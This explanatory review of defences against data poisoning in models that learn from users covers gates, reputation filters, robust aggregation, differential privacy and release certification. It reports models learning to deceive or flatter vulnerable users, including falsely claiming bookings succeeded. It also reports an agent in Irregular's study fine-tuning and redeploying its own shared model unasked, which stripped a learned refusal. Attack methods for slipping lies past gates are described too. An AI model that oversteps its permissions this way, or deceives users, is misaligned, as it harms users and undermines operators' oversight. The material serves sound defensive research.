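Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor, with the user's vulnerability as the trigger. As with a deliberate backdoor, standard tests mostly missed it, because general test questions don't contain the cues that set off the behaviour. Scores on tests for toxicity and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) often stayed the same after training, even when all users had rewarded bad answers. When only 2% of users had done so, the scores didn't differ from the original model's.

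Two remedies helped only in part. The first was to mix conventional safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up as much as 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. They did improve the model's scores on the safety tests, so an operator could wrongly conclude that the remedy had worked.

The second mitigation used another language model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm. In the booking setting, however, the model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter was less likely to detect. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed most of the obvious cases, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline ones.

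Keeping a separate adapter for each user is one way to contain deliberate poisoning, but Williams and colleagues expect it to make this problem worse, because the model could adapt even more closely to whatever each user rewards. Paid raters pose less of this risk because the model usually has no information about who will rate it.

The study's main weakness is that no real people took part. Language models may reward flattery more consistently than people do, and in one setting users who followed harmful advice always had a good experience afterwards. In the main 2% experiment, the background information hinted that the vulnerable users were gullible, although the effect persisted when Williams and colleagues removed such hints. They found similar behaviour in other models with up to 27 billion parameters. ChatGPT became excessively flattering for a time in 2025, which suggests that the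 concern also applies outside simulations.

### Models that change while they work

In the experiments described so far, training took place between conversations. *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of updating four models during chat sessions. This raised their compliance with harmful requests by 13 percentage points on average, compared with sessions without updating.

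An AI agent may also start the training itself. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published by the security firm Irregular in September 2026, examines this in a system where the same model powered both a coding agent and an application that the agent maintained. The model was open-weights, meaning that an organisation can download its parameters and run it on its own machines. The application translated plain-language requests into a query language that Irregular had invented, and at first it got none of the test queries right.

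Irregular told the agent that users were receiving wrong answers and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. The instructions didn't mention training. The agent could edit the application's code, but it also had access to the model's weights and training tools, and could deploy a new version. It identified the model as the source of the problem, fine-tuned it, and replaced the old version. Because the agent and the application loaded the same checkpoint, this also changed the model that future copies of the agent would run on.

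Agents proposed fine-tuning more often when they had access to training tools and weights, and less often when the application had a clear fix that didn't require changing the model. Capable models sometimes proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested training, although they were less reliable at completing the whole update. The invented language probably made training more attractive, because the model couldn't have learned the language beforehand.

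The repair could affect much more than the faulty queries. In further tests, an updated model reproduced sensitive information from its training data after it had lost access to the original source. Irregular also showed that an agent's update could remove a refusal the model had learned. Both changes affected every service and agent that used the shared model. Testing only the query translator would not have revealed either of them.

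Irregular's tests didn't include an attacker, but they suggest that one could influence a model by filing false complaints if an agent builds its training set from users' complaints. This could happen even if the operator never decided to train on user data. Irregular recommends that operators decide explicitly whether an agent may change the model, and that they evaluate and approve the new version before deploying it. An agent without permission to replace the shared checkpoint could still train a copy, but the copy would not reach users unless someone else deployed it.

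## Experiments: deciding which incoming data to learn from

An operator who trains a model on user data can add a gate, a check that each item must pass before the model learns from it. Each gate measures a proxy for truth, such as how unusual an item is, how reliable its sender has been, or whether the item contradicts what the model has already learned. A gate therefore admits false items that look normal by its measure and blocks true ones that look abnormal.

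### Outlier filters

The simplest gates reject unusual data. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, tested three of them on logistic regression, a linear classifier, updating it after every example. Each example is a list of numbers x with a label y of +1 or −1. The norm filter accepts x if its length is at most R. The centroid filter accepts x if it lies within a distance τ of the average of its class. The Slab filter considers only the direction from one class average, μ₋, to the other, μ₊. It rejects examples for which this score is too high:

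|(μ₊ − μ₋) · (x − μ_y)|

When the classifier learns from an example labelled +1, it adds a positive multiple of x to its parameters. An attacker who wants to move the parameters from θ to θ* therefore sends examples that point along θ* − θ. The norm filter can't prevent this because it accepts short examples in every direction. Wang and colleagues prove that each such example shrinks the remaining distance by at least a fixed proportion, so the attacker gets close quickly. Lowering R slows the attack but also makes the filter reject honest data.

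The centroid filter has the same weakness if τ is so large that the accepted region includes the origin, the point where every number is zero, because the attacker can then send short examples in any direction. If τ is small enough and the class averages lie on the right side, every accepted example pushes the model away from the attacker's target, so the attacker can't reach it with any number of examples. The Slab filter works similarly, but in the tests it could block the attack while accepting 70% to 80% of honest examples.

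In a second set of tests, the attacker supplied 10% of a stream and tried to cause errors throughout the run. The data were breast cancer records, film reviews, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The Slab filter did best on all four datasets. Error was usually lowest when the filter accepted 70% or 90% of the honest examples, since stricter settings removed too much of what the classifier needed to learn.

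The damage also depended on the difficulty of the task. Wang and colleagues construct two cases in which the learner uses the norm filter and the attacker adds one example for every ten honest ones. With a single feature, the attacker can't cause errors on more than 10% of the honest examples. With 10,000 features, only one of which appears in each honest example, the attacker can almost certainly cause errors on at least half of the first million honest examples, because one poisoned example can shift all 10,000 parameters slightly while an honest example corrects only one.

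All these results assume that the operator sets the filter using clean data. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) studied offline training in which the filter's own data included the poison. Adding 3% poisoned data raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's from 12% to 29%. The attacks got past several common kinds of outlier detector. One of these attacks did poorly in Wang and colleagues' online tests. They attribute this to the attack ignoring the order of the data, but it may also have done poorly because their filters were set using clean data.

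Field training makes it hard to keep a filter both clean and current. As honest data drifts, averages from an old clean dataset go out of date, and the filter starts to reject good examples. If the operator updates the averages using recently accepted data, an attacker can move them gradually, as with Kloft and Laskov's detector.

### Filters on people

One bad message may not raise suspicion, but many from the same person form a pattern. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested whether Meta could use such patterns to learn from helpful users and ignore trolls. In their benchmark, each simulated user supplied about ten chat messages and labelled each one safe or unsafe. A classifier had to learn to tell safe messages from unsafe ones using 200 messages from equal numbers of helpers and trolls.

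To find suspicious labels, the system trained on part of the data, predicted the labels of the rest, and noted where users disagreed with the predictions. It could then drop the disputed messages, drop every message from users with too many disputes, or combine the two. The table gives the final classifier's error rates on clean test data.

| What the system removed | Helpers only | Trolls who reverse 80% of labels | Trolls who mark everything safe | Trolls who send only subtle unsafe messages, marked safe |
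|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% | 31% | 21% | 21% |
| Disputed messages | 5% | 19% | 20% | 31% |
| Users with many disputes | 6% | 23% | 20% | 38% |
| Both | 5% | 12% | 10% | 28% |
| All troll data, with perfect knowledge | 4% | 8% | 6% | 5% |

The combination worked best against most trolls. Removing whole users also discards the correct labels that a part-time troll supplies, and checking only single messages ignores the sender's record. All these filters increased the error rate when trolls sent only subtle unsafe messages. Ju and colleagues suggest this happened because the classifier had no correctly labelled examples of such messages to learn from. That may not fully explain the increase, because the error rate rose even when removing whole users discarded 63% of the troll data and no honest data in this test.

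Ju and colleagues also scored 527 messages that people had sent to BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to the public in 2022. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes the chatbot's purpose as collecting conversations for further training. Ju and colleagues identified poor messages better when they took the sender's other messages into account than when they scored each message alone, but they didn't train a model on the results of this test.

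Xu, Ju and colleagues did train on this kind of data in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023). They classed about a quarter of 227,637 conversations as adversarial because a safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of the messages in each. Much of the feedback from these conversations still seemed genuine, so ignoring everyone who was rude to the chatbot would have discarded useful votes.

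Filtering users helped only slightly. A classifier trained on 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes predicted paid raters' verdicts with 80.7% accuracy, and dropping users who often disagreed with its predictions raised this to 82.0%. Training on 22,928 labels from paid workers gave 88.8%, although this comparison favours the paid labels because paid workers also supplied the test answers. People judged 94.4% of the new chatbot's responses good, compared with 85.3% for the old one. The new chatbot's training also used paid labels and existing safety datasets, so this improvement is weak evidence of the filter's effect.

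Later work estimates how carefully each person votes. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, show users two answers, one from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. If careful people prefer the stronger model's answer with probability μ, a user chooses it with probability

½ + η(μ − ½)

where η is 0 for someone who clicks at random and 1 for someone fully attentive. In simulations, dropping the fifth of users who seemed least attentive raised the trained model's win rate against its starting version by 1 to 6 percentage points. When the same model wrote both answers, the filter had nothing to measure and gave no improvement.

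This method can miss a careful hostile user. Someone who reverses one vote in ten and casts the rest honestly chooses the stronger answer with probability 0.9μ + 0.1(1 − μ), which equals ½ + 0.8(μ − ½). The system would rate this user as fairly attentive, with η = 0.8. An attacker who wants to plant one false claim, as in the *LLM Hypnosis* experiment, could therefore hide the votes for it among honest ones.

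In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) account for hostile voters by giving each person a trust value and reversing the votes of anyone whose value is negative. In 200 simulated runs with three reliable people and one hostile one, their method always learned the correct preferences. With one reliable person and three hostile ones, it always learned the opposite preferences and reversed the reliable person's votes. As in the two-world argument, votes alone can't show which group is reliable, because reversing all the preferences and all the trust values predicts the same votes. The method treats the majority as reliable, but on a public service, an attacker who can easily open accounts may be able to become the majority.

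Filters that select whose data to learn from can also exclude honest users. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (2026) describes a federated learning test with five honest and two malicious participants, in which an older defence reduced one honest participant's influence to almost nothing for most of the training. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that removing raters who answered inconsistently reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Methods such as the one in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) assume that one true preference lies behind conflicting ratings. When people hold different values, such a method could wrongly treat people with a minority view as unreliable.

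### A stream of true and false claims

Neither kind of filter examines whether a claim is true. In *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (October 2026), Metales and Grabenheinrich compared several gates that look at the claims themselves. They generated facts about 120 invented people, such as birthplaces and professions, and put 400 true ones into a stream. No model could have known these facts beforehand.

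They then added lies at several rates, including 30% (171 lies) and 50% (400 lies). Half of the lies were false claims about the invented people. The other half contradicted real facts that the model had already learned, using false alternatives from the CounterFact dataset. Later tests added 100 legitimate updates, which were known facts whose values had changed in the world of the experiment.

The learners were two Qwen models, with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, and a Llama model with 3 billion. Each learned through an adapter, in chunks of 16 claims, and replayed some claims it had accepted earlier. Metales and Grabenheinrich could switch each of the following checks on or off.

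| Check | What it measures | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | Whether the claim is new to the model | The model learns only claims it finds improbable |
| Judge | Whether another system considers the claim true | The model learns only approved claims |
| Prior conflict | Whether the claim contradicts what the original model believed | The system holds contradictory claims back |
| Evidence route | Whether a trusted source states the same thing | The model learns a held-back claim if a source supports it |
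| Regression test | Whether an update damaged unrelated knowledge | The system rolls back a harmful update |

Surprise is the average of −log p over the tokens of the claimed answer, where p is the probability that the current model gives each token. The threshold was 1, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 37% per token. Some recent continual learning methods use surprise to choose what to keep, because a model learns little from text it can already predict.

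A lie about a known fact is also surprising, because the model predicts the true answer. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model learned whatever was surprising, it absorbed 99% to 100% of these lies and 68% to 86% of the lies about invented people. A lie about a known fact counted as absorbed if the model then ranked the false answer above the true one. When it could answer freely, the model stated 98% of these lies, but when the questions were reworded, no system tested stated more than 37% of them.

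Most of the damage came from training on an unfiltered stream rather than from selecting surprising claims. Metales and Grabenheinrich also trained a model on randomly chosen claims, using as many from each chunk as the surprise rule would have selected. About a quarter of the training claims were lies under either rule. The model absorbed 88.9% of the lies about known facts with random selection, compared with 99.5% with surprise.

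### Judges and regression tests

With a judge that was always right, the model learned 86% of the new facts, kept 98% of its old ones and learned none of the lies. Metales and Grabenheinrich then simulated judges that were right 60% to 90% of the time. The share of lies the model learned closely followed the share the judge had wrongly approved. Less accurate judges also rejected more true claims, so the model learned fewer of the new facts.

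The regression test was meant to catch lies that the judge missed. After each update, it checked whether the model had become less confident in the right answers to 200 known facts. It went through them in batches of 25 and stopped once the evidence for or against damage was strong enough. If it detected damage, the system discarded the whole update. Metales and Grabenheinrich set the test's threshold using runs without lies, so that ordinary learning would rarely trigger it.

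| Judge's accuracy | Updates rolled back per run | Lies among learned claims, without test → with test | New facts learned, without test → with test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 26.3 | 22.2% → 22.0% | 60% → 46% |
| 70% | 38.3 | 15.3% → 14.7% | 67% → 40% |
| 80% | 15.3 | 9.8% → 10.2% | 71% → 63% |
| 90% | 2.0 | 5.3% → 5.3% | 80% → 79% |

The test slowed learning without filtering out the lies. With the 70% judge, the model absorbed 20% of the lies instead of 31%, but only because it learned less of everything. A lie about one fact barely changes answers about unrelated facts, and each discarded update also contained true claims. The SpamBayes defence missed targeted attacks for much the same reason. A test built from questions close to each new claim might do better, but Metales and Grabenheinrich did not try one.

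### When a real change looks like a lie

The prior-conflict gate needs no judge. It asks the original model, from before any field training, for its own answer to the question behind the claim, and calculates

gap = surprise of the claimed answer − surprise of the model's own answer

The system holds the claim back if the gap is at least 6, which means the claimed answer is about 400 times less likely per token. In a pilot that used the current model instead, the system held back 46% of true claims because training had made the model overconfident in patterns it had just learned.

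Metales and Grabenheinrich use the AUC (area under the curve) to measure how well the gap distinguishes lies from true claims. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen lie has a larger gap than a randomly chosen true claim. A value of 1 means that every lie has a larger gap than every true claim, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUC isn't the share of claims that the gate classifies correctly, which also depends on the threshold.

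For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the AUC for distinguishing lies about known facts from true new facts was 0.83. The threshold of 6 held back 76% of these lies and 27% of the new facts. For lies about invented people, the AUC was 0.49, because they contradicted nothing the model had already learned.

The AUC for distinguishing lies about known facts from legitimate updates was only 0.53. The gate held back 77% of the lies and 75% of the updates. The gap measures only contradiction with the model's old knowledge, and an honest report that an office has a new holder contradicts that knowledge just as a false report would.

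The design of the experiment made this result likely. Both the lies and the updates replaced known facts with false alternatives from CounterFact, and the experimenters decided which replacements would count as true. The experiment is therefore close to a laboratory version of the two-world argument. In practice, some real changes may be more plausible than a random falsehood, but an attacker can also choose plausible lies.

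An even simpler measurement, the original model's confidence in its own answer, separated lies about known facts from new facts just as well, with an AUC of 0.84. This measurement doesn't use the claim, so the gate seems to detect mainly whether a claim concerns something the model already knows.

The gate would also produce many false alarms on a stream with few lies. If 1% of incoming claims were lies about known facts and the rest were true new facts, then at the rates above the gate would hold back about 35 true claims for every lie. In the experiment, placing the gate before the judge reduced judge calls by 43%. But even with the evidence route, about 180 of roughly 670 claims per run were left for someone to review. Metales and Grabenheinrich did not measure how much effort that review would take.

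### Trusted sources and planted ones

The evidence route lets the model learn a held-back claim when a trusted source states the same value. The following results are for a stream with 30% lies, a simulated judge that is 90% accurate, and sources for half of the true claims.

| System | Real updates learned | New facts learned | Lies about known facts believed | Lies per 1,000 learned claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
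| Judge alone | 90% | 81% | 18% | 44 |
| Judge and prior conflict | 24% | 60% | 7% | 32 |
| Judge, prior conflict and evidence route | 62% | 72% | 9% | 24 |

The route recovered many of the updates that the prior-conflict gate had blocked. When every true claim had a source, the model learned 98% of the updates. No lie could enter through the route because the experiment gave no lie a matching source. Lies fell from 32 to 24 per 1,000 mostly because the route let in more true claims, and the share of lies the model believed rose slightly.

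Metales and Grabenheinrich then let the attacker plant matching sources for some of the lies about known facts. With planted sources for 10% of them, the route admitted four lies per run. With 30%, which took only about 26 planted sources per run, it admitted 18, and the share of lies about known facts that the model believed rose from 8% to 29%. Of every 1,000 learned claims, 65 were now lies, compared with 41 for the judge alone in the same runs, so the extra protection had made the system worse.

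Honest but outdated sources also caused problems. When 30% of the sourced updates came with a source that still gave the old value, the share of updates learned fell from 63% to 48%.

### Safety and coverage of real judges

The simulated judges were equally likely to accept a lie and to reject a truth. To see what errors real judges make, Metales and Grabenheinrich used two language models as judges, phi4 with 14 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion, both running on their own computer. They distinguish a judge's safety (how few lies it accepts) from its coverage (how many truths it accepts).

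| Claim | Accepted by phi4 | Accepted by Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lie about a known fact | 5.9% | 4.0% |
| Lie about an invented person | 0.5% | 0% |
| True new fact with a source | 99% | 65% |
| True new fact without a source | 0% | 0% |
| Real update with a source | 30% | 40% |
| Real update without a source | 4% | 1% |

Both judges were safe but had poor coverage. They rejected every true claim about the invented people that came without a source. They also rejected most real updates that came with a source, even though they were told that any source they received was correct. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was similarly cautious in an earlier test without updates. It approved about 1% of the lies but rejected about half of the true claims, almost exactly those without a source.

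The instructions may have contributed to this caution. They required the judge to act as a strict fact-checker and answer only "True" or "False", so it could not express uncertainty. A more capable judge might handle sourced updates better, but without a source it would still have no evidence about an unknown person.

The evidence route partly made up for the judges' caution because a claim with a source could bypass them. With this route, the share of updates that were learned rose from about 20% to nearly 50%. Lies per 1,000 learned claims fell from 23 to 9 with phi4 and from 21 to 5 with Llama 3.2, again assuming that nobody could plant a source.

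Every claim in the stream was a single fact about one subject. The results don't cover instructions, opinions or conclusions that depend on several facts, all of which users might try to teach a chatbot. The learners were also small. The gap worked no better in the two models with 3 billion parameters than in the smaller one, but this is weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger.

Metales and Grabenheinrich tested one attacker who adapted to a gate. This attacker had a copy of the original model and submitted only lies with a gap below 6. Just 23% of the lies about known facts qualified, but each submitted lie was 4.4 times as likely to pass both the prior-conflict gate and the judge. With phi4 as the judge, its chance rose from 2.6% to 11.5%. An attacker could also screen lies against phi4, since anyone can download it, but they did not test this.

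## Methods for limiting, testing and undoing an update

None of the gates in the previous section kept out every false claim, so an operator has to plan for poisoned data that reaches the training step. The defences below appear in the order they apply to an update.

### Capping each contributor's influence

Suppose ten people each propose a change to one parameter. Eight honest people send +1 and two hostile ones send −50. The usual rule is to take the mean.

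| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (8 × 1 − 2 × 50) / 10 | −9.2 |
| Clipping to size 2, then the mean | (8 × 1 − 2 × 2) / 10 | 0.4 |
| Median | The middle of the ten values | 1 |
| Trimmed mean, without the two highest and two lowest | The mean of six values of +1 | 1 |
| Trimmed mean, without the highest and lowest | (7 × 1 − 50) / 8 | −5.4 |

In the last row the operator trimmed too little, and one −50 stayed in. A trimmed mean is safe against extreme values only if the operator removes at least as many values from each end as there are attackers, and operators rarely know how many there are. *PoCQ* (2026) notes that Krum, a rule that picks the one update closest to its neighbours, also requires the number of attackers.

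In a real model, each update is a list of thousands or millions of numbers. The median and trimmed mean treat each parameter separately, while clipping treats the whole list as a vector u. If the vector's length ‖u‖ exceeds a limit τ, the server multiplies every number by τ/‖u‖, which shortens the update but keeps its direction.

Clipping limits the harm from malicious updates but doesn't remove it. If honest updates are +1 and a share v of contributors send −τ, where τ is the clipping limit, the mean is (1 − v) − vτ, which is positive only while v is below 1/(1 + τ). Attackers therefore need more than a third of the contributors to reverse the update when the limit is 2, but just over 9% when it is 10. A tight limit is safer, but it also shrinks the updates of honest people whose data is unusual.

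All of these rules count contributors, so one person with many accounts can get around them.

### Tests of these rules in federated learning

Most of the evidence comes from federated learning, because each participant sends a separate update. *A Little Is Enough* (2019) reported that small changes to many parameters evaded all the defences of the time. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *SoK* that the attackers estimate the mean and standard deviation of the honest participants' values for each parameter, then set their own values slightly to one side of the mean, within the normal spread.

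Hostile values placed close to the honest average can shift the median more than the mean. Suppose nine of 25 participants are hostile and the honest values follow a bell curve. If all nine hostile values sit one standard deviation below the honest average, the mean falls by 9/25, or 0.36 standard deviations. The median is the 13th value from the bottom. Nine hostile values and three honest ones lie below it, so it is the fourth-lowest honest value, about 0.7 standard deviations below the honest average.

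Attacks published by 2021 assumed that the attacker controlled up to a quarter of the participants. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) objected that for Google's phone keyboard, with about a billion installations, a quarter would be 250 million phones. They tested much smaller shares. With plain averaging, accuracy on three datasets fell by 0.1 to 2 percentage points when 0.1% of participants trained on poisoned data, and by 3.7 to 10 points when 0.01% sent manipulated updates.

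Shejwalkar and colleagues call plain averaging highly robust on this evidence, which seems generous, since a ten-point loss of accuracy is large when only one phone in 10,000 is hostile. Their case for simple defences is stronger. With clipping or another robust rule, even 1% of hostile participants lowered accuracy by less than one point in most settings. Limiting how much data each participant could contribute also worked well against poisoned data, and a chatbot company could similarly limit votes per account. The tests covered only attacks on overall accuracy, not backdoors.

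Results look worse in recent tests with many more attackers. In *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning*, Shome and Eiers (2026) made nine of 25 participants hostile. The table gives final accuracy on CIFAR-10, where random guessing scores 10%.

| Rule | Hostile values inside the honest spread | Honest direction reversed and enlarged | Updates kept within the distances between honest ones |
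|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 52.3% | 10.0% | 19.4% |
| Median | 34.8% | 14.0% | 10.9% |
| Trimmed mean | 40.5% | 10.0% | 22.0% |
| Krum | 23.7% | 48.0% | 17.7% |
| DnC | 57.3% | 51.3% | 58.8% |
| CRAFT | 58.8% | 54.1% | 57.8% |

The plain mean beat the median and trimmed mean in the first column, as the calculation above suggests. No classical rule did well in all three columns. DnC, which looks for suspicious directions across all the updates and removes the updates that score highest, performed well, but the operator must specify how many attackers to expect. In CRAFT, Shome and Eiers's own method, the server compresses each update, measures what the compression loses, and gives less weight to updates whose compression losses differ from the majority's. CRAFT needs an honest majority whose data is fairly similar. The tests did not include clipping or backdoors.

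Small groups are especially vulnerable to coordinated attackers. In *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026), two coordinated attackers among six participants raised the prediction error to 84.0 when updates were combined using the trimmed mean, compared with 37.3 using the median.

Krum and the median also conflict with privacy, because they need each participant's update, while secure aggregation shows the server only the sum so that it can't reconstruct anyone's data. In *LiBRA* (Tijani, Jiang and Liu, 2026), each participant sends a short summary of how its model responds to artificial inputs, which is 100 numbers for ten classes, and the server uses the summaries to choose whom to trust. In tests where all participants had similar data, this stopped every attack that the full comparison stopped. However, participants compute their own summaries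 and could forge them, a problem that *LiBRA* leaves to future work.

### Differential privacy as a limit on poison

Differential privacy began as a way to hide whether a person's record was in a dataset. It requires that changing one record barely alters the probability of any outcome of training. For two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible models,

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S)

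A smaller ε means a tighter limit. To enforce the limit, the operator clips each example's effect and adds random noise to each update. Most practical versions also allow a small probability that the limit fails.

The same inequality limits the effect of poisoning, whatever the poisoned records contain. If k records differ, the factor becomes e^(kε). Suppose ε is 0.1 and training on clean data would produce a certain fault with probability 1 in 10,000. Ten poisoned records can raise that probability to at most 2.7 in 10,000, and fifty can raise it to at most 150 in 10,000. With a hundred, the factor is about 22,000, so the upper bound exceeds 1 and no longer limits the probability.

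This limit gives little protection against the 250 documents that created a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. An operator could strengthen it by lowering ε, but that requires more noise, so the model learns less from everyone. The limit applies to honest corrections as much as to lies. It also covers one record at a time, so to limit each person's influence, an operator has to treat everything that person sends, across all updates, as one record.

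### Limiting how far the model moves

Another group of defences restricts the whole update, whoever supplied the data. The operator can take smaller steps, penalise distance from a trusted version, or mix trusted examples into each batch. *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) measures how well such limits confine an update to its intended subject. The study did not include attacks, but its results matter here because poisoned data often does harm on subjects the operator never meant to change.

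In one test, a language model with 7 billion parameters was trained to file science and technology news under business. Outside news classification, 21.8% of its multiple-choice answers then differed from the old model's. Some of these changes arose because each news category happened to keep the same answer letter throughout the training data. After the options were shuffled, the figure was still 7.9%.

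The usual remedies either did little to limit unrelated changes or also removed much of the intended change. The original version of this update changed at least 12.1% of the unrelated answers in all nine combinations of learning rate and training length. In tests on two models and two kinds of update, penalizing the distance between old and new parameters, or replaying the old model's answers, left between 6.5% and 20.4% changed. Scaling the adapter down to a quarter of its strength reduced the range to between 4.4% and 7.5%, but also removed about half of the intended change in news filing.

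What worked was to penalise changes in the answers themselves:

loss = loss on the new data + β × average KL(old model's answer ‖ new model's answer)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is averaged over prompts collected before the update, which need no labels because the old model supplies the answers. With this anchoring term, 1.8% of the unrelated answers changed in the shuffled test, and the model still learned the new filing rule.

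The prompts had to match the format of the questions the operator wanted to protect. General chat text barely helped. The steps also had to be small. When Usama and Qadir trained all the weights at a higher learning rate, the anchored news update still changed 14.4% of the unrelated answers.

Anchoring protects only behaviour that the anchoring prompts elicit, so an attacker could still add a backdoor with a secret trigger. If the old model is already poisoned, anchoring helps preserve the effects of the poison. It also makes it harder for the model to learn about a real change in the world if the anchoring prompts cover whatever has changed.

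Removing an adapter is a cruder remedy, and it works only if the operator hasn't merged the adapter into the main weights.

### Poison that waits for a later update

The poison can also come from whoever supplied the original model. *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* (Lee, Patil and colleagues, 2026) studies models that someone has altered to behave safely until a customer trains them further, even on harmless data. One such model complied with none of the harmful test requests at first, so a safety test at delivery would have missed the problem. After training on school mathematics problems, it complied with 61.5% of them.

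The standard remedy is to mix examples of safe behaviour into the training. With 50 such examples, compliance fell to zero, but the model refused 44% of harmless requests in a test of excessive caution, compared with 0.8% without any defence.

Lee and colleagues therefore add a penalty only when an update needs one. They store 50 harmful requests, the model's own safe response to each, and a harmless version of each request. Before each training step, the program takes a trial step and compares the resulting model with the original. It adds the penalty if the safe response has become less likely for the harmful request or more likely for the harmless one.

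With this method the model complied with 1% of the harmful requests and refused 2% of the harmless ones. After three rounds of training on different subjects, it complied with 1.5% and refused 3.6%, while an undefended model complied with 73% of the harmful requests. The method was less reliable for one small agent that works from screenshots, which still took harmful actions in 14.2% of tests on average. The method also depends on the operator having suitable harmful requests to store, and on the original model showing some safe behaviour to copy.

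### Testing the candidate before release

Data held out from the new batch may contain the same poison as the rest of it, as in the experiments with blurred images, so an update should be tested on data from sources that users can't reach. The test data should also be recent enough to reflect drift and play no part in training. Average accuracy isn't enough, because a rise on common requests can hide a fall for one language or one group of customers.

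*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) proposes a formal rule for deciding whether a new model should replace the old one. The operator first divides the test data into subgroups, or slices, and sets the largest acceptable drop in performance for each. Both models then answer the same questions. The new model replaces the old one only if there is enough evidence that any drop is within the limit for every slice; otherwise, the old model stays.

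Developers more commonly release a model unless the test finds significant harm. This makes a model more likely to be released when the test is weak, since a small or noisy sample seldom reveals harm. In one simulation, Zhang and colleagues used 32 slices with 512 examples each. The new model was 2.2 points worse on one slice, where the limit was 2. The common rule allowed its release in 99.7% of trials, and the certificate in 2.6%. Because the harm was only just over the limit, the contrast looks starker than it would for a badly damaged model.

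The guarantee is that the procedure has at most a 5% chance of releasing a model that exceeds the limit on any slice. It holds if:

- the operator chose the slices and limits before seeing the results;
- the examples in each slice are independent and representative of that slice;
- the candidate was final before the test began.

Testing many candidates on the same data violates the last condition. In the simulation, testing 100 harmful candidates and accepting any that passed led to a harmful release 97.5% of the time. Correcting for the number of candidates reduced this to 3%.

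The procedure needs a lot of data. In tests on handwritten digits, with only 35 to 37 test examples per digit, it kept the old model in every run, even in a series where further training had raised average accuracy from 94.8% to 95.9%. For scores between 0 and 1, the simplest version of the rule subtracts a safety margin of √(2 ln(1/α)/n) from the measured difference, where α is the permitted error rate and n is the number of examples. With 36 examples and α = 5%, the margin is 41 percentage points, while the limit in this test was 3. Even a model that scored exactly the same as the old one would need about 6,700 examples per digit to pass.

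Frequent updates make this harder. To keep the total risk at 5% over a year of weekly releases, an operator could allow each release a risk of about 0.1%, which more than doubles the number of examples needed. If each release may also lose up to 3 points, the losses can add up to a large drop over the year unless the operator also compares the model with a fixed older version.

A poisoned update can pass the test if the inputs it targets don't have their own slice. An operator can define a slice for medical questions in Portuguese, but not for a trigger phrase that only the attacker knows.

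### Running the new model beside the old one

Live traffic contains requests that no test set covers. The operator can send a copy of each request to the candidate model, give users only the old model's answer, and compare the two models' answers.

*Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) uses such comparisons to reduce the number of labels needed. If two classifiers disagree on 1% of requests, their error rates can't differ by more than one percentage point, whatever the right answers are. An update that changes very few classifications can therefore pass without any labelling. This is an efficient check for accidental damage, but a backdoored model could also pass it.

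An update that is supposed to change behaviour will fail a limit on total disagreement. Usama and Qadir avoid this problem by having the developer declare which requests the update should affect. The developer publishes a digital fingerprint of the declaration before training, so nobody can change the declaration afterwards. The operator then counts changed answers to requests that the declaration doesn't cover.

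The certificate puts an upper limit, such as 5%, on the share of those answers that changed, and has at most a 5% chance of being wrong. It assumes that the audited requests are independent, come from the traffic the model serves, and played no part in training or choosing the candidate. The error bound still holds if an operator watches the count continuously and stops once the evidence is good enough. Stopping this way with an ordinary test, recalculated every five requests, wrongly passed 33% of updates whose true rate of changed answers was exactly at a 2% limit.

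None of the updates trained with ordinary adapters met the 5% limit. Six anchored updates did, after 200 to 1,750 unlabelled requests. The count also includes changes that accuracy scores miss. For example, a medical update raised accuracy on other subjects by 1.1 points, but 7.7% of the answers on those subjects switched between right and wrong.

An average over all traffic can still hide concentrated damage. One update that planted false facts changed only 5.3% of all answers outside its scope, but about 90% of those about closely related facts. A targeted attack would look roughly like this. The certificate also doesn't count changes inside the declared area, so it offers no protection against an attacker who poisons a medical update with false medical claims.

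It also works only for short, definite answers. In open-ended chat, merely running the old model with a different batch size changed the substance of 11% to 21% of its responses, and no update could meet a 5% limit. The bounds also add up, so twenty updates that may each change 5% of answers could together change all of them.

### Releasing in stages

With a staged release, the operator gives the new version to perhaps 1% of users, watches complaints and error rates, and then widens the group. This limits how many people a bad update reaches before someone notices.

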